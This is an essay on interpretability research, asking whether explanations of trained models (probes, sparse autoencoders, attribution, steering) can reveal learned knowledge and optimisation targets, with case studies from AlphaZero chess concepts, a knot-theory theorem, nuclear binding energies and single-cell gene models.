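# Whether explanations can reveal what an AI system learned and what its optimisation targeted

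## What an explanation is asked to show about a trained model

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes, in terms a person can follow, what the model computes or why it gives a particular output. People want explanations because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. Developers choose a network's structure, a body of data and a numerical measure of success, and an automatic procedure then sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them. The finished model may contain regularities that nobody knew about, or work towards something its developers did not want. Interpretability researchers develop methods for detecting both, but they disagree about how much those methods can reveal.

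A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and the units' values for a given input are the network's activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that performance improves. In the simplest form, the training objective $L(\theta)$ is the model's error with weights $\theta$, and each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, a small move (scaled by $\eta$) in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a system that learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward to increase instead of an error to reduce. Developers can influence the weights only through the objective and their choice of data and network.

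### Four goals in one clinical system

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) briefly mention a clinical system that its designers optimise for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. With some invented details, this example can illustrate four different things that people often mean by "goal".

Suppose a hospital's intended goal, whether or not anyone can write it down, is for its patients to have fewer heart attacks and live longer. Heart attacks take years to show up in the records, so the hospital uses a proxy, blood cholesterol, which a laboratory can measure within weeks. An engineer then turns the proxy into a formula, such as the average fall in cholesterol after three months among patients who returned for a second blood test. This formula is the training objective, and it already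 differs from the proxy because it leaves out patients who stopped taking the pills and never returned. The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour works to bring about. It might be low cholesterol, or it might be something like "prescribe the highest dose on offer" if high doses and large falls went together throughout the training records. In that case, the records could not be used to tell which goal the system had learned.

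*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the intended goal and the training objective is inevitable, because a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function and no such function fully captures a developer's intent. Chatbot developers, for example, often train a second model on human or AI feedback and use its scores as the reward, but those scores are also only a proxy for what the developers intend.

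A model can also learn a goal that differs from its training objective even when that objective is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example in which a game-playing agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they call a faulty objective goal misspecification. One system can have both problems.

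In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in a small grid game. Agents gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields protected them from monsters but earned no points. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, whereas an agent trained on games of 100 steps did not. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

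### Where the problem statement is incomplete

Plenty of systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim list ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that the need for explanation comes from an incomplete statement of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. In the cholesterol case, a small trial leaves a wide margin of error around a drug's effect, and more patients narrow it. Omitting adherence (whether patients keep taking the pills) is a different sort of fault, because no margin of error includes it and a million more records of the same kind would not correct it.

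Doshi-Velez and Kim name five cases of incompleteness: scientific understanding, safety, ethics, mismatched objectives and multi-objective trade-offs. They include safety because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and ethics because people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. The other three are directly relevant to what a model learned and what its optimisation targeted.

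A user who wants scientific understanding wants knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is, so it cannot serve as a training objective. The best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) shows how far the training objective can be from what the user wants. A medical researcher may want to discover causes, as with smoking and cancer, but the objective is usually just to minimise error, "a feat that might be achieved in a purely correlative fashion". His best example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct for the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would withdraw the treatment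 that had lowered these patients' risk.

The cholesterol case is an example of mismatched objectives, because the system optimises a stand-in for the ultimate goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe an engineer who studies engine data to build a better car, for whom a model that predicts engine failures is only a means. Lipton argues that all demands for interpretability have this kind of mismatch in common, between what supervised learning formally optimises and what matters in use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but typically cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality.

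Objectives can be hard to trade off even when each is well defined. Privacy can compete with accuracy, and people may know exactly what they mean by each without knowing how much of one they must give up for the other. Similarly, higher doses of a drug may lower cholesterol further but cause more side effects. If an engineer trains the system on a weighted sum of cholesterol and side effects, the weights determine how much of an increase in side effects is acceptable for a given drop in cholesterol, and the patients never see that trade-off.

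All this shows why someone would want an explanation, but not that any method can supply one. The cholesterol system suggests a reason for doubt, because even a perfect list of everything it depends on would omit adherence. A doctor might notice the omission, but a reader who had never thought about adherence would not. Lipton also warns that explanations made after the fact can be plausible and still mislead, especially when their makers optimise them to satisfy an audience.

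### The main methods

Attribution scores each input or internal feature by how much it contributed to an output. The LIME method, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. If a model diagnoses flu, the scores might show that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned the snow as a feature the classifier might be using, compared with 12 before.

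Distillation into a simple model is meant to explain a complex model's behaviour across the whole range of inputs rather than in a single case. A researcher runs the complex model on many cases and trains a small model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce its answers. A tree distilled from the cholesterol system might assign the highest dose to every patient above some threshold. The tree may reach its answers in a different way from the original system, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that it is hard to keep such global copies accurate around individual cases.

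Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict how particles accelerate. One component of the network handled each pair of particles, and they searched for a formula that matched that component. On simulated systems, the method could recover the force law behind the simulation. Working on one component at a time also makes the search feasible. If two unknown formulas have a billion candidates each, searching for them separately means trying two billion candidates instead of $10^{18}$ combinations.

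A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from another network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, which compute only weighted sums. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

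Probes require a researcher who already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. A single unit in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $x$ as a longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$. One common version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

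where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples. The labels come afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature and guesses what they share.

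Steering means changing a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Peng and colleagues recount that the AI company Anthropic found a direction in a model's activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and manipulated it to produce a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. Li and colleagues steered a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. They edited its activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one square, and found that this let them control the network's predictions.

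### Present in the model, or used by it

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it to produce its output. Much of the disagreement about explanations concerns this distinction.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that probes can find in it. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then erased this information by training a probe, deleting from the activations the direction it relied on, and repeating this with new probes until none did noticeably better than 59%. If BERT depended on phrase boundaries, its word predictions should have become less accurate, but their accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing parts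 of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property harmed BERT's predictions.

One limit of this experiment is that BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by a little under one percentage point. The erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the 85% that the final prediction relied on phrase boundaries.

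A model can carry information that it does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word representations the models started with, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when models started from random ones.

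A model can also fail to use information it needs. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials in which the model answered incorrectly.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability findings by the evidence behind them, using a chatbot's refusals as an example. If certain activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is readable from that layer. Probes and sparse autoencoders by themselves supply only this kind of correlational evidence. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that they affect refusal under the conditions of the test. Steering, like replacement, is an intervention. Neither kind of result shows that this is *the*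 refusal mechanism, or what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.

In practice, correlation can be a poor guide to the effect of an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single autoencoder features in four pairs of model and autoencoder, and compared the results with predictions from a linear probe. Among features that had any effect, the probe predicted the direction correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, were correct in 91% to 97% of cases.

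A successful intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partly compensate, so the change they see reflects the rest of the system's response as well as the part they disabled.

### What was learned and what was targeted

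People use explanation methods to ask two questions, the first of which is what the model learned. Some researchers answer that trained models have learned regularities that people don't know, and that the right method can turn these into concepts or formulas a scientist can use. Others reply that an explanation describes the model and not the world, since a model can predict well from correlations that would fail if the treatment or hospital changed. Hu and colleagues take a middle position. They treat a mechanism in a model as a source of precise hypotheses about the model's subject, which must then be tested against evidence from outside the model.

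An explanation may also be asked to show what the optimisation targeted. On one view, an objective leaves enough of a trace in a model's behaviour and activations for an explanation to reveal it, even if the model does not state it, and perhaps to show which goods the optimisation gave up for others. On the opposing view, an explanation can narrow the candidate objectives but cannot pick one without further assumptions, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. In the hospital's records, for example, aiming for low cholesterol and aiming for the highest dose lead to the same behaviour.

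## The case that trained models hold knowledge people can extract

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a trained model comes from chess and pure mathematics. Chess players have written down what they know for centuries, so they can usually tell when an idea is unfamiliar. Mathematicians can go further and prove a relation once something draws their attention to it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its internal representations nonetheless corresponded closely to many human chess concepts. However, they looked only for concepts that people already had, and a player who wants to learn from AlphaZero needs new ones.

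In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that humans lack. They picture knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows, so H−M is what only humans know and M−H is what only the machine knows. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both the commentators and Lee. They argue that most interpretability research tries to fit M into the overlap.

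A program can also be superhuman just because it calculates more, without any special knowledge, so Schut and colleagues need a definition that separates knowledge from calculation. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and require that teaching it to another player or program helps with a task. This definition covers only whether something useful can pass from AlphaZero to another player or program, and leaves open whether AlphaZero understands anything.

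### Searching for a concept that nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore how the game might continue. The search produces one line of play that it rates best and many that it rates worse. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero often chooses a line because some concept, such as the activity of its pieces, is more present along it. They look for a direction in the network's activations that captures this difference.

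Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of one layer at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same step of a worse line. The concept is the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The product $v^\top z$ measures how strongly a position shows the concept. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few of the layer's thousands of units. (Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros meets every constraint at no cost. A working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two lines.)

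When AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add constraints from worse lines that branch off one or more moves later, which narrows the set of vectors that fit. They acknowledge that this search would miss a concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

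The researchers chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counting the independent directions that the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The raw descriptions of the board spanned nearly the same number for both (728 and 730). The researchers also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so the concepts they found were probably ones that AlphaZero acquired late in training.

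Most of the vectors the search produces are not useful: some represent familiar ideas, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered the vectors for teachability. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions that satisfy the vector's constraints. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished program's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

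Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes of the surviving concepts brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less, so the improvement did not come only from having a stronger teacher.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept's vector as a weighted sum of $k$ typical directions from the human games, then as a weighted sum of $k$ typical directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match at every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 were teachable, and about 17 of those were also novel.

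"Novel" has a fairly weak meaning here. The human games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the filter tests whether a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters'. A concept that grandmasters know well could therefore count as novel if they rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues concede that any new chess concept will resemble old ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They say the novelty lies in the kinds of position where AlphaZero applies the concept.

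### Four world champions take the test

Schut and colleagues recruited four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each of them puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In phase 1, the players solved puzzles unaided. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no label or description of the concept. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3.

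| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(For grandmaster 4, the published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, or 44%, better than the printed 7 of 15.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Grandmaster 4 solved one more puzzle than before, and grandmaster 3 solved two more. Looking at each player separately, only the rise from none to five would be surprising if it were luck. The pooled rise from 25% to 47% is stronger evidence. If every puzzle were equally hard and independent of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance two or three times in a hundred.

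Schut and colleagues also compare scores concept by concept. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes with eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles has a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence that the players did better in phase 3.

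It is harder to say why the four players did better, because there was no control group. All of them studied the selected concepts, and nobody studied an equal number of random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison the researchers had made with the student network. A player might have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so are harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but giving random positions to a few more grandmasters would have tested it. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and call the result a proof of concept. They wanted players at the frontier of human knowledge, and there are few of those. They gave each player different concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people would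 be able to learn.

Another weakness is that a solution counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's, so players got no credit for an equally good plan but could get credit by learning to predict AlphaZero's habits. This matters less in chess than it would elsewhere, because imitating a much stronger player is usually a way to improve, and because players can follow AlphaZero's lines and check them. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, which puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 and retreats to e3 only after Black chases it away by moving a pawn to h6. The detour seems pointless until a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn's move has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

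The players saw examples selected using the vector, without an explanation in the ordinary sense. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples of one concept have in common. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, linking it to gaining space and recapturing material. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn something new from AlphaZero, but nobody has yet put into words what the players learned.

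### Where human concepts fade

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later studied how much of a strong chess model's play human concepts can describe, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper. The model has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, using three kinds of probe, one adapted from the method of Schut and colleagues. In layers 2 to 5, the best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

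Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. This is consistent with a large M−H, but they compared early and late layers of one network, not weak and strong players. The late layers have to produce a move, and once the move is determined, the network may discard information about who controls the centre. That would lower the probe's accuracy even if no alien concept replaced the human one. To show that the deeper layers hold knowledge, somebody would have to find it and teach it to people.

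The same team tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess scored about 1 to 12 percentage points lower on Chess960, depending on the concept and the method. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. The model also plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, so its knowledge of knights and open files seems tied to familiar positions.

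### A theorem about knots

In the grandmaster test, AlphaZero supplied the right answers. Mathematics offers a way of checking that does not involve the model at all.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched without being cut. Some invariants are geometric and come from the shape of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature $\sigma$, a whole number. The two kinds belong to quite different branches of mathematics.

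Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between them. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. To find out which inputs mattered, they gave each input $x_i$ the attribution score

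$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

which is how strongly the network's error $L$ responds to a tiny change in that input, averaged over all the knots in the dataset $\mathcal{X}$. Three inputs stood out. They were the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation $\mu$ and the longitudinal translation $\lambda$, which describe the shape of a tube-like surface around the knot. A new network that received only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

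The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, with $\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$ for a knot $K$. If a path leaves a loop around the tube at a right angle and runs along the knot until it returns to the loop, the natural slope measures how far the path has drifted around the tube, relative to a standard lengthwise curve. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For example, the knot 12a52 in the standard tables has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8, so the slope and twice the signature differ by 2.6. A straight-line prediction of the signature from the slope alone was right 78% of the time, as accurate as the original network.

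The mathematicians' first conjecture was that the gap between $2\sigma$ and the slope is never more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant, where the volume is that of the space around the knot in its natural geometry. Several large datasets supported this, and it was false. The researchers built about 36,000 unusual knots out of braids in order to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples among them. They then proved a corrected version. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot $K$,

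$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \, \frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}.$$

Most knots are hyperbolic, meaning that the space around them has a particular kind of curved geometry. The new term $\text{inj}(K)$, the injectivity radius, is small when that space has a very narrow part, which is rare in practice. The evidence suggests that $c$ could be as low as 0.3.

The proof is in a companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. The proof constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge, limits how complicated the surface needs to be, and applies an older theorem that computes the signature from any such surface. The argument does not use the network, so the theorem would hold even if the attribution scores had misdescribed the network. The theorem also covers infinitely many knots that were in no dataset, and the failed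 conjecture shows why that matters. A proof is an especially strong form of the outside evidence that Hu and colleagues ask for.

For the same reason, the theorem is no evidence that attribution describes a network faithfully. A misleading score could have led to a true theorem by luck. The second network is better evidence of faithfulness, because it needed only the three inputs with the highest scores.

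### How much the explanation contributed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) says the network contributed little to the knot result. He divides the project into eleven steps and finds that two used machine learning. Those two steps showed only that three of the twelve inputs largely predict the signature, and the network did not supply the formula for the slope. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were so few inputs, the relation was simple and there were nearly three million examples.

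Later work partly supports Davis. *KAN* (2024), which introduced a type of network designed to be easy to interpret, reanalysed the same knot data and concluded that many such discoveries may be possible on a personal laptop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the credit much as Davis does, attributing the concept, the conjecture and the proof to the mathematicians.

The relation was still new, and in a heavily studied field. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), it surprised some topologists because the slope and the signature had seemed to be different kinds of quantity. It is no less of a discovery because a simpler tool could have found it. But Davis's argument does weaken the idea that the network held hidden knowledge that only an interpretability method could extract.

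The 2021 project had a second result, in representation theory, and Davis himself accepts that deep learning did much more in this one. It concerned graphs, some with 362,880 nodes, that each have an associated short polynomial. A 40-year-old conjecture states that the polynomial can be worked out from the graph alone, without the labels on its edges. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomials from unlabelled graphs, then used attribution to identify the parts of each graph that most affected its predictions. Those parts contained more edges of one type, called extremal reflections, than expected, although the network had never received the edge types.

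The mathematicians had not anticipated this, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler pieces. A graph can have several such splittings, and they proved that a formula computes the polynomial from the pieces of one particular splitting. They checked the others on more than three million graphs and conjectured that the formula works for all of them, which would settle the 40-year-old problem. Conventional statistics is not much help with graphs of this size, so this is a better example than the knots of experts learning something new from an explanation. Davis points out that nearly every step, including the design of the network, still required deep knowledge of the problem.

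Without a proof, such a search yields only correlations. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes a systematic attempt to predict knot invariants from one another, which found surprising correlations. Most of the interesting ones were between single pairs of invariants. The correlations may point to further theorems, or they may turn out not to hold in general, like the conjecture that the braids refuted.

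### Recovering what physicists already knew

The knot theorem is a discovery because nobody knew the relation beforehand and a proof confirmed it independently of the network. In a rediscovery, a method finds something in a model that researchers already knew to be true, so they can confirm the finding immediately but learn nothing new about the subject.

A good example comes from nuclear physics. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict measured properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, including the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. The networks received the number of protons $Z$ and the number of neutrons $N$ as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. (Many of the networks also had to predict $Z$ and $N$ as numbers, which could teach them the order, but networks without that task learned it too.)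 Physicists have had a good approximate formula for the binding energy since 1935:

$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C \frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A \frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z).$$

Here $A = N + Z$, and the $a$'s are constants fitted to measurements. The terms stand for the nucleus's volume, its surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, the imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the tendency of each kind of particle to form pairs.

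The networks arranged the proton and neutron numbers in order along a helix, with even numbers separated from odd ones. Networks with clearer order and wider separation made better predictions for nuclei outside their training data. The researchers extracted the directions along which the last hidden layer's activations varied most and compared them with known physics. The direction with the most variation closely resembled the volume term. Another resembled the pairing term, which depends on whether $N$ and $Z$ are even or odd. A third had a staircase pattern that is absent from the 1935 formula but present in the shell model, a later theory in which certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially significant.

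These patterns were not just artefacts of the analysis. A few such directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, and stretching the helix shifted the predictions by a constant amount, much as changing the volume term would. However, the researchers found the matches by comparing the network's directions with a list of terms from physics. A direction that matched nothing on the list could have been new physics or noise, and the researchers could not tell which from the comparison. The method is therefore a useful check for known physics, but it cannot establish that the network learned something new.

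Kitouni and colleagues tried to go beyond the list by using symbolic regression to turn the last layer's features into a formula. It predicted binding energies better than the 1935 formula, but they found it less interpretable. They hope to turn the network's departures from the shell model into readable correction terms. These would matter most for nuclei that no laboratory can make, such as those in neutron stars, but nobody has measurements of those nuclei to check the corrections against.

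Physicists have since reported findings they present as new. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) calls the aim "explainability for discovery" and gives examples from cosmology. Researchers train a network that compresses its data into a few internal numbers, each ideally with a separate meaning, and then measure how much information these numbers share with known physical quantities. Some studies have recovered the independent factors behind the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies, and others have reported new connections, such as one between a halo's structure and its history.

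All such claims face the objection, also raised in *From Observation to Insight* (2026), that an explanation describes the model and not the world. In the knot case, the proof answered this objection. Cosmologists cannot prove a theorem about halos, so they need to check any connection they find inside a network against new observations or simulations, just as a pattern from a medical model needs to be checked against data from new patients.

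## The case that explanations describe the model and not the world

Doctors and cosmologists have to check what they find inside a model, because a model can predict well without working the way the world does. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf build a general argument about scientific discovery on this point, starting from the difference between predicting and explaining. If you know the angle of the sun, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow or the shadow's length from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Training that rewards only accurate prediction does not favour models that capture this difference.

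Posner and colleagues think the evidence is mixed on whether models that predict well learn real mechanisms, as many interpretability researchers hope. Sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that match known binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. But models of single cells seem to have learned statistical associations between genes, and models that accurately predicted planets' paths had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is often the model rather than the tools for interpreting it. If nothing in training encouraged a model to organise its knowledge into mechanisms, researchers may find none to extract.

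Their remedy is to train for explanation as well as prediction. They propose (but have not built) "mechanistic world models", which would hold a library of reusable mechanisms and combine them differently for each system. Training would minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \Omega_p + \Omega_c,$$

where $\Omega_p$ penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ penalises a failure to reuse mechanisms across systems. They concede that larger models might develop some of this structure through scale alone.

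### Four steps from the phenomenon to the reader

An inference from a model to the world is reliable only if four conditions hold. The data must reflect the phenomenon, the model must capture the structure in the data that matters, the explanation must be faithful to the model, and the reader must draw the right conclusion from the explanation.

The way data are collected can create misleading patterns. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Attribution maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the small left and right markers. The maps were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive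 and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps displayed a marker the same way as a patch of diseased lung, so only someone who knew where the images came from, or what radiologists look for, could tell that the marker was irrelevant to the disease.

An explanation can also fail to match the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation may leave out the computations that influenced the output. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies for faithfulness, and different proxies can give different results. For example, a probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT, but erasing them did not harm the model's predictions.

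People can misread an explanation even when it is accurate. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied features from six vision models. They showed people images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions highlighted. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, while others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Those who wrote descriptions were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions agreed least for that model, and the other participants' clicks were least accurate for it.

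The remaining step, from the data to the model, is the one Posner and colleagues care about most. Models of single cells are the best place to examine it, because biologists can raise or lower a gene's activity and observe the effect.

### Genes that are active together

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Both are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, and their "attention" weights set how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another. The papers that introduced the models presented these weights as a way to infer which genes regulate which others. But two genes can be active in the same cells (co-expressed) without either regulating the other, for example because a third gene switches both on.

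Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared the weights with experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time, to test whether high weights picked out the genes whose activity then changed. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

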